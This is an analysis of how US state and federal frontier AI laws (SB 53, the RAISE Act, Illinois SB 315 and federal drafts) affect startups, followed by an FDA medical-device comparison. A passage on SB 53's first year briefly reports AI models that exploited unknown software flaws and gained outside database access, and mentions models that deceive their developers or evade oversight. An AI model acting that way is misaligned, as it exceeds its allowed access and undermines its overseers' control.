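Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 mostly made the bill less demanding. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe and to count the quality of a company's own safety protocol for or against it. It also wanted to abolish the planned state division for frontier models. Those changes reduced the legal risk for every developer. Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete a rule that would have made sellers of computing power and covered models publish uniform prices. As Anthropic said, the rule had little to do with catastrophes, but it would have given startups some protection against discrimination by their suppliers. The final bill did not contain the rule.

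In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what Wiener had dropped from the vetoed bill, including the annual audits, the shutdown capability and the duties before training. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for startups. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved OpenAI duplicate work, and any smaller developer that signed one could have qualified too.

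Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A sceptic would point to this because such a rule, like Europe's code of practice, weighs more on a newcomer. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size is hardly a startup in the usual sense.

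Since then, according to ifeng, Anthropic has pushed for laws stricter than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei credits the company with a key role in Illinois. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million. WIRED was less sure, because a handful of young companies might soon reach it. Those companies are also the most likely to threaten Anthropic, but by the time they reached the threshold, they would have the revenue to pay for compliance. Until then, Anthropic would carry costs that they didn't.

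### The federal bills of 2026

The debate moved mainly to Congress in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that was 269 pages long, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. OpenAI published a blueprint in the same week as the draft. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. OpenAI would have to comply with those national laws, and it would deal with one government instead of many.

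Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The loudest complaints came from people who want strict regulation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

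Anthropic's draft also made it hard to stop a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

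Taken one at a time, these requests affect Anthropic and a smaller frontier developer as follows.

| What Anthropic sought | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on a smaller rival |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties mainly after harm (SB 1047) | Less legal risk | Less legal risk |
| No uniform price rule (SB 1047) | Free to charge customers different prices | Less protection as a buyer |
| SB 53 and stricter state laws | Full duties | Lighter duties until revenue passes $500 million |
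| Evaluators without a licence (federal draft) | Cheaper audits | Cheaper audits, but a certificate that buyers trust less |
| Only a court can block a model (federal draft) | Less risk of a blocked release | Less risk, but less money for a court case |
| Federal override of state frontier laws (federal draft) | One set of rules | One set of rules, and a larger saving relative to its size |
| No federal power to set standards (federal draft) | Keeps its own methods | No official method to copy |

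Only the price rule and the lack of standards clearly favour Anthropic over a newcomer. Hashim objects to the lack of standards because the law couldn't keep up with the technology, but the lack would also hurt entrants. If Commerce can never define what counts as a safe model or a competent evaluation, a startup has no published protocol to follow and has to work out what the large laboratories do.

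Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security at AI companies. A strict security rule could burden newcomers more than anything in the table, but it is also one of the easiest rules to justify on safety grounds, because a stolen model is dangerous no matter who trained it.

The rest of the draft looks like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government. Hashim thinks so too, and the June export controls had recently given the company a reason to want that protection. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length and argues that when dangers are irreversible, the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Application startups would have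 mixed interests. They lose their supplier, as they did in June, if the government acts too readily, but they would suffer from a disaster like everyone else.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Cimino called that wording "not precise enough" and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Amodei later said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. By then he had again publicly asked Congress for his own set of rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) calls the reception outside his company chilly.

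### Capture in the other direction

Specialists seem to worry more that large developers will keep regulation weak than that they want heavy regulation to keep others out, which is the usual charge. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some policy goals too heavily. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy.

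Interviews with 17 people can show what experts suspect, but not how often companies succeed. Later events mostly fit those suspicions, though. Large developers helped defeat SB 1047, and SB 53 passed after Wiener removed its most expensive duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals have failed and moderate ones have become law. Even the company that most favours regulation circulated a federal draft weaker than the bill already before Congress.

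Investors also have an interest in light rules, but they are less often accused of capture because they speak for startups. Andreessen Horowitz is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI laws. Anthropic has funded opposition to the group. According to Transformer, both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI when they fought SB 1047. If the bill had protected OpenAI from competition, those stakes would have gained value while their other investments suffered. Their opposition suggests they expected the bill to hurt their holdings overall, but it doesn't show whether the harm would have fallen on new companies or on OpenAI.

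A developer that wanted to use a safety law against startups could simply ask for low thresholds, or for a licence that takes a year to get. The large developers' main proposals on these bills contain neither, apart from Altman's testimony in 2023, which included an exemption for small companies.

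## State laws that exempt small developers: California, New York and Illinois

Three states have frontier AI laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. All three laws use the same two tests, one for training compute and one for revenue, and only companies that meet both take on the expensive duties. None of the laws sets low thresholds or requires a licence.

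### California's two tests

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model still seems to be exempt, because the definition depends on how much compute the startup itself has used or intends to use. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation counts as large even if it has no revenue of its own.

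A frontier developer below the revenue line has four duties:

- When it releases a model, it must publish some basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
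- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and it must tell them their rights.

The first duty is very light, since a developer can meet it with the model card it would probably publish anyway. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing would break the law without risking a fine under it. Its employees can still sue it for retaliation.

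A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and takes account of national and international standards. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

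None of this requires the state's approval, so SB 53 adds a fixed cost of entry but no compulsory wait. For a smaller frontier developer, that cost is perhaps a few days' work per model.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law was originally tougher. JD Supra describes a version that counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. It also covered some models trained on a larger model's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced the test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

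Illinois followed in July with thresholds that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "materially identical" to the other two. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
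| Large developers register | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers share the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |

New York also exempts universities in the state that do academic AI research. The amendment published by the New York State Assembly (2026) allows the state's regulator to add reporting requirements later, so a company can't be sure that the list of duties is final.

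The most significant addition in Illinois is an audit that checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers have never conducted a formal audit. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included an audit, but delayed it until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois starts two years sooner, so a company that has just become large may have to compete with Google and OpenAI for the same few auditors.

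Fees could also burden newer companies more. New York and Illinois charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but neither the New York amendment nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* specifies how to calculate that share. If regulators divide the cost equally, a company with $510 million in revenue will pay as much as Google.

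### Three invented firms

Suppose three companies release models in all three states in 2028, when every duty applies. Training costs here follow Grok 4's rate.

**Alder** trains a model with 3×10^25 operations for about $30 million and had $40 million in revenue last year. **Birch** trains one with 2×10^26 operations for about $200 million. It has raised $3 billion from investors but had only $20 million in revenue. **Cedar** trains a model the same size as Birch's and had $510 million in revenue in 2027.

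| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | No | California, Illinois | California, Illinois |
| Give safety staff an anonymous channel | No | No | California, Illinois |
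| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Send regulators summaries of internal risks | No | No | Yes |
| Register and pay fees | No | No | New York, Illinois |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | Illinois |

Alder has no duties under these laws because its model is below their compute threshold, and that would still be true if its revenue grew to $600 million. The model is above the European compute threshold, so Alder would have more duties if it sold the model in the EU.

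Birch has to publish a page or two per model and set up a procedure for incidents. The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to others, so Birch wouldn't have to publish those pages for a model it used only internally.

Cedar becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. The Illinois audit duty begins 90 days after a company first qualifies, so Cedar's begins at the end of March. The Future Society estimated that compliance for a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of Cedar's revenue. Cedar's actual cost could be higher or lower, because the estimate was for a stricter European draft but left out the Illinois audit and the fees. Even ten times the estimate would be only 3% of Cedar's revenue.

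### The first year in force

Of the three laws, only California's applied in 2026. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incident reports, and the attorney general must report each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

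*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists three basic questions that are still open: which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how the state should sort through incident reports. A company near the revenue line therefore knows it will need a framework but has little idea how detailed an adequate one must be.

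The same report mentions AI models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases. SB 53 would not necessarily require a developer to report such an event, because a critical safety incident has to involve death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government hears about enough serious cases. A broader definition would make sense for safety, but it would also burden companies like Birch, which rarely have anything to report under the current one.

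John Bailey supports the laws' general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That a free-market think tank published this view suggests the laws are fairly light, but it doesn't show how they have affected startups.

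SB 53's effect on market entry will be difficult to measure. Economists could study GDPR because it covered millions of firms, but SB 53 covers very few, and those with the heaviest duties are already established. If one more or one fewer laboratory opened in 2026, nobody could tell whether the law was responsible.

SB 53 may also help newcomers slightly. Large developers have to publish their frameworks, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive details, so a company like Birch can read for free how several rivals test their models, years before it has to write its own framework. The published frameworks describe the incumbents' methods and have no official approval.

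### Compute, spending or revenue

A threshold in a frontier AI law has to identify both dangerous models and companies that can afford to comply. Compute roughly measures danger, and revenue measures what a company can pay. Spending on compute partly reflects both.

The argument for basing exemptions on revenue follows from Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that SB 1047 would cover startups with plenty of funding but little left for lawyers. Investors provide that funding for chips and researchers, so a company without sales can pay for compliance only by spending less on both. Under a revenue test, a startup doesn't have to comply until it has income from customers.

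The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed aiming frontier regulation at large developers instead of at particular models or uses. The argument is that a company's safety depends partly on things no single model reveals, such as its security and who can stop a release, and that one company-wide framework covers these better than separate rules for each model. SB 53 partly takes this approach, but a company's revenue matters only if it trains a large enough model.

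SB 53 tells the Department of Technology what makes a good threshold. A developer should be able to work out early whether the law covers it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. The three measures do quite differently on these criteria:

- **Compute.** A developer knows it early, but outsiders often have to guess, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4.
- **Spending.** A developer knows its budget, but the total depends on whether it rents or buys chips and which failed runs it includes. Most of these records are private.
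- **Revenue.** Last year's figure is known when the year begins, and accountants already check it. It is public for listed companies, though a private startup may disclose nothing.

As training gets cheaper, developers with less money cross a fixed compute threshold, but the revenue test exempts most of them from the heavier duties. New York's original spending test would have protected them less, because it counted everything a company had ever spent on training frontier models, and any company that kept training them would eventually have reached $100 million.

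The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of frontier AI imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. California's yearly review could prevent that, but the department conducting it can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them.

### A laboratory with billions and no customers

The most serious objection to these exemptions is that they cover companies like Birch, which has trained a model as large as Cedar's, with the same potential for harm. Birch doesn't have to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks, and its $3 billion in funding doesn't affect its exemption.

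The gap is odd because SB 53 covers dangers that arise before anybody outside the company uses a model. It requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. A laboratory that uses its models only internally has little revenue almost by definition, so it is exempt from this requirement even though it has the most reason to make the assessment.

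Small models may also be dangerous, a concern Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. New York's original rule on models trained from a larger model's outputs would have covered some of these cases, but the amendment removed it.

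Supporters of the exemptions can reply that the largest models usually acquire dangerous abilities first. If the leading companies have to test and disclose, governments get some warning and can change the thresholds before smaller developers catch up. That is a reasonable defence of exempting Alder. The warning may be short, though, because smaller developers can copy the leaders' methods and computing keeps getting cheaper.

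The reply doesn't work for Birch, which is already at the frontier. The exemption also saves Birch little money, since $1.5 million is less than 1% of what it paid for one training run. Staff time is a better argument for the exemption. The Future Society assumed that a model of this size would occupy five people for about five months, and five people are a tenth of the staff at a 50-person laboratory.

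Legislators could close the gap by treating a developer as large if either its revenue or its yearly spending on compute exceeded a high threshold. If the spending threshold were $200 million, for example, a company like Birch would need a framework, but one that had only just reached 10^26 operations would not. Legislators could also waive the registration, fees and audit until the company had revenue. This would make entry slightly more expensive for perhaps a handful of very well-funded startups, but that seems justified in order to know how they manage the same risks as Google.

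### The line at $500 million

A threshold can also discourage growth. If duties begin suddenly at $500 million, a company might try to stay at $499 million.

Some French companies keep their reported headcount just below 50, where many labour rules begin, including the duty to set up a works council. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, estimated a much lower cost, equivalent to a one-off payment of about an average employee's annual salary plus a 0.04% payroll tax. A later paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu attributes much of the bunching below 50 to firms that under-report their staff, which would mean that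 the threshold affected reported headcounts more than actual hiring.

The incentive to stop growing at the threshold is weaker under SB 53. Suppose the heavier duties cost Cedar $1.5 million a year and it keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Cedar would gain from holding its revenue at $500 million only if it would otherwise have exceeded that by less than $3 million. If the duties cost ten times as much, the range would widen to $30 million. A company of that size growing at 50% a year adds $250 million, so it would probably grow past the whole range within a year. It also couldn't avoid the duties by splitting in two, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates.

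The compute threshold creates a sharper jump in duties for a rich company. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with just under 10^26 operations has no duties, but slightly more training would subject it to all of them. It might well stop training early to avoid them, especially if its customers don't need the very best model. But a company that size is hardly a startup, and its choice wouldn't keep other companies out of the market.

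Research on American firms suggests that exemptions can create a problem for companies that have just outgrown them. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, uses data on occupations and job tasks to estimate that firms spend an average of 1.34% of their payroll on complying with regulation. The share rises with firm size, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls, probably because many rules exempt small firms, while very large ones spread the cost over more staff. The estimate is based on employees' pay, so it may miss some of what small firms spend on outside lawyers.

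Cedar is in the middle of that curve because it has lost its exemption but doesn't yet have a compliance department like Google's. Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to start building compliance systems well in advance, so they pay some of the cost while still officially exempt. A gradual start would help. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, and California could do the same for its framework requirement.

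### Which state laws burden startups

A company that can comply with one state's law may still struggle to comply with fifty. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, argues this using the example of a startup whose 13% profit margin turns into a 7% loss. The piece credits researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, but the figures match Wu and Liu's simulation. That simulation used invented inputs, so the figures don't measure what any state's law has cost.

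The article's example is a three-person team that builds a tool for screening job applicants. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would require nothing of that team, but other state and local laws might. The argument makes more sense when these two groups of laws are treated separately. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes many state AI laws, accepts the distinction in *AI Policy Contagion*, which describes the patchwork as several patchworks, including one on algorithmic pricing.

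Hiring rules are one example of a real burden. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools, and the companies that sell these tools often have to help with the audit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI systems that affect important decisions. In testimony at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of R Street quoted the state's own governor as saying the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers". The law covers many application firms, most of which will never train a frontier model.

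California's privacy rules give an idea of the cost. Based on the official hours and wages that Rinehart cites, the rules on risk assessments and automated decisions together cost up to about $48,000 in the first year, or 1.6% of a $3 million seed round. If ten states adopted versions so different that no work carried over, the cost would reach about $480,000, or 16%. In practice, much of the work would carry over, and California's privacy law exempts many small companies that hold little personal data. But inconsistent state laws could plausibly decide whether a seed-stage startup like this enters a market.

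For now, frontier developers seem to face similar rules in all three states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* emphasises that the definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork". A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too, and it can use much the same framework in all three. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audit begins. The extra work consists mostly of two registrations and separate reports to each state.

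An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation raises the more serious possibility that one state could require a change to training that another prohibits. A farmer can build different pig pens for Californian customers, but an AI company can't afford to train a different frontier model for each state, so it would have no good way to comply with both. The three current laws avoid this conflict because they regulate documents, reports and audits. California and Illinois also prevent their cities from adding their own frontier AI rules, which avoids similar conflicts within each state.

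A small developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duties under California's or New York's law, wherever it is based. This is true even though California, unlike New York, does not limit its law to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. For these developers, the two laws are exceptions to the claim by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, that many state AI bills burden "even small developers with no ties to those states".

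The agreement between states may not last. CSIS compared a wider set of bills and found that states still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation. R Street reports that some states are combining frontier rules with laws on children's online safety. Such a bill could impose duties on small application firms even if its frontier section exempted them.

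Congress could replace all of these laws with one national law, but proposals to do so often treat them as a single problem. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, reports that the Trump administration cited both Colorado's law and RAISE to defend its plan to override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful overall. A national frontier law would spare Cedar some duplicate registrations and reports. It wouldn't help the three-person hiring startup unless Congress also overrode the state laws on hiring, privacy and automated decisions, many of which protect people from harms that a frontier safety law doesn't address.

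## Medical devices: what happened when the US regulator published its requirements

Under the three state laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission, but the maker of a new heart stent can't sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the earlier entry condition example, that kind of wait cost far more than the paperwork. The FDA has published detailed guidance for some types of device, so economists can measure whether guidance shortens the wait.

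### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency divides them into several thousand types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three classes by risk. All manufacturers must register with the FDA and follow some general rules (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, 2016), but most of the burden depends on the class. The shares and costs below come from Rogers (2025), *Regulating the Innovators*.

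| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Low | Moderate | High, or not yet understood |
| Example | Tongue depressor | Daily-wear soft contact lens | Extended-wear soft contact lens |
| Usual requirement before sale | Registration | Show that the device is like one already on sale | Show that it is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |
| Share of device types | 41% | 56% | 2% |
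| Average FDA-related cost | A small fee | $24 million | $75 million |

A Class II manufacturer files a "510(k)", named after a section of the law, to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, with the same intended use and similar technology. It also has to follow any "special controls" for that type of device, which are published requirements that address the type's known risks, much as European AI standards are supposed to do for high-risk software. For example, one guidance document sets the special controls for tests that measure the drugs cyclosporine and tacrolimus.

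If a device isn't similar enough to an existing one, its maker normally has to get Class III approval. Since 1997, the maker has been able to ask the FDA to put the device in a lower class instead.

### Where the $24 million and $75 million come from

Both cost figures come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), an industry survey answered by 204 companies with a median of 33 employees. A device makers' association and the National Venture Capital Association, which later opposed SB 1047, supported the survey and sent it to their members. Makower ran a device development company and was a partner at a venture capital firm.

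Companies chose whether to answer the survey. About 31% of the device makers' association's members answered, as did about 17% of the venture-backed companies the survey could have reached. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method.

On average, the companies spent $31 million to take a Class II product from concept to clearance, and $94 million for a Class III product. The survey links $24 million and $75 million of those totals, respectively, to the FDA. Clinical trials make up much of the Class III figure, and a responsible company would have run some of them even if no law required it.

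The Class II figure can't be typical. The FDA cleared about 3,000 products by that route in 2009. At $24 million each, they would have cost $72 billion, more than half the value of the American device industry's shipments in 2006. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that the companies that answered were probably working on new technologies that needed clinical data, rather than simple extensions of old products.

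The survey is more useful on the cost of delay. Each extra month in the approval process cost a company more than $520,000 for a Class II product and $740,000 for a Class III product. The FDA reported an average of about nine months for Class III approvals, whereas companies reported 54, because the FDA counted from the formal application and companies counted from their first contact with the agency, which could be years earlier. In between, companies negotiated the design of a clinical trial and then ran it, which took 21 months on average. Guidance that only speeds up the final review would therefore affect a fairly small part of the wait.

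### The first company waits longest

Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School studied how long companies spend in the approval process in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). Her data cover three decades of FDA approvals (1977 to 2007, according to a 2014 draft), including those of coronary stents and silicone breast implants. She compared the first company in each new category of device, the pioneer, with the companies that followed it.

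Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the process than followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that moved early.

One explanation is that devices vary much more than drugs. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern describing drugs as a fairly homogeneous category that the FDA has regulated for decades. A breast implant and a pacemaker have little in common, so knowing which trial design suits one does little to help the FDA judge the other.

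According to Stern, a pioneer might be delayed because reviewers don't understand the technology, or because nobody knows what data the application should contain and how to evaluate them. She found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which points to the second explanation. The pioneer's application helps to settle what the FDA wants, and later companies benefit without having paid for that work.

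The published paper estimates that the delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. On Makower and colleagues' figure of $94 million, 7% would be about $6.6 million. Earlier accounts of the research describe the loss as 7% or 8% of the product's expected lifetime revenue, which could be a very different amount. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of a talk by Stern, also puts the delay at 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies that this time is only three or four years.

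Small companies seem to avoid being the first to market a new kind of device. In the earlier versions of the research, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The published paper also finds that small firms are less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with delay hurting them relatively more. This doesn't prove that regulation is the reason, because small firms may also lack the money to invent and market a new kind of device.

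### What changed when the FDA published guidance

Stern also looked at nine devices for which the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, which implies a fall from roughly 15 months to nine. These numbers come from earlier versions of Stern's paper. In the published abstract, Stern says only that guidelines "meaningfully" reduce approval times, but Rogers (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators*, cites the published paper for the same 40%. At $740,000 a month, approval 6.1 months sooner would be worth about $4.5 million to a Class III applicant.

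The guidance may not have caused all of this. FDA staff can't write useful guidance until they have reviewed a few devices of a given type and worked out what to ask for. By then they would probably handle the next application faster even if they published nothing. Companies also learn from earlier applicants. So the publication date might just mark when FDA staff and companies had learned enough.

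Stern's finding about novelty is some evidence against this. If reviewers had been slow because they were still learning about the technology, the most novel devices should have taken longest, and they mostly didn't. But reviewers can also learn procedure through experience, and nine devices are too few to separate the effect of learning from that of publication. A better test would use guidance that staff had finished but, for some unrelated reason, didn't publish for a year or two. If approvals sped up only after publication, we could attribute the speedup to the document itself. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to think that guidance caused part of the 6.1-month fall.

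Stern's main results don't include the number of small firms that entered before and after guidance appeared, which is a bigger gap for the question of entry. Rogers's 2023 version describes the 40% as a saving for "newer firms", but Stern measured later entrants to a type of device, and a later entrant can be a large company with decades of approvals. Small firms would plausibly benefit more, since they have less money to survive a delay. *FDA Device Approval Process Stifles Innovation, Industry Survey Finds*, in Becker's Spine Review, describes a Northwestern University survey in which device companies complained of unclear guidelines and small companies had more trouble with the FDA than large ones. The survey collected opinions and did not count new firms.

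Guidance can also create work for applicants. The law firm WSGR reports that the average 510(k) application has grown by more than 150% since 2009, to about 1,185 pages, and that reviews take 32% longer, though guidance is only one possible reason for the longer applications. FDA reviewers use a template that incorporates the latest guidance, so they are more likely to notice when an applicant has ignored a "suggestion", and companies have to treat advice as a requirement. Stern's figures measure time in the approval process, so they leave out the hours that staff spent preparing for it.

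### When the FDA moved devices to a lower class

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, did count new firms. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class as evidence about it accumulates. Rogers studied 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and a larger group, including ventilator tubing, that moved from Class II to Class I. He left out moves to Class II that a manufacturer had requested, since a company might request one because it has new products ready.

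He used the difference-in-differences method, as the GDPR studies did, to compare the affected devices with similar device types that never moved, with types that treat similar conditions, and with types that the FDA moved only later. He prefers the first comparison. In the decade before the moves, the affected devices had followed much the same trends as the comparison groups.

The timing also seems to have had little to do with new technology. The FDA took about ten years to consider the contact lens move before announcing it in 1994, because the data it needed were in manufacturers' confidential applications.

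This table shows yearly averages for each type of device, using Rogers's preferred comparison.

| | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firms applying to the FDA | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Experienced firms entering this type | 0.28 | +1.38 | No data | No data |
| New devices submitted | 0.95 | +3.00 | No data | No data |
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
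| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, entry by firms that had never applied to the FDA rose by 600%. Patent filings rose by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. These estimates replace those in the 2023 version, which were a tenfold rise in new firms and a 200% rise in patents and submissions.

The 600% increase is so large partly because almost no new firms were entering before. Across all 12 types, fewer than one new firm a year had applied to the FDA, and after the moves about six a year did. That is a real change for markets that had been nearly closed, but it is a small number of companies. About three experienced firms entered a type for every completely new one, even though the percentage increase for experienced firms was smaller. In the patent data, by contrast, many more new firms filed, and there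 was no clear change among established ones.

Rogers checked whether the new companies were subsidiaries of big ones. He sampled 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after a move in 2008 and found that only one was a subsidiary. Some of the new products probably existed already. Device submissions jumped immediately after the moves, whereas patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that some companies brought over devices they were already selling in Europe.

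The moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on innovation. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, but the increase in total patents isn't statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Prices for medical procedures that use the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports this as 32%, but his figure is a change in logarithms. The estimate shrinks to about 13% when he uses human coders instead of a language model to match devices with procedures.

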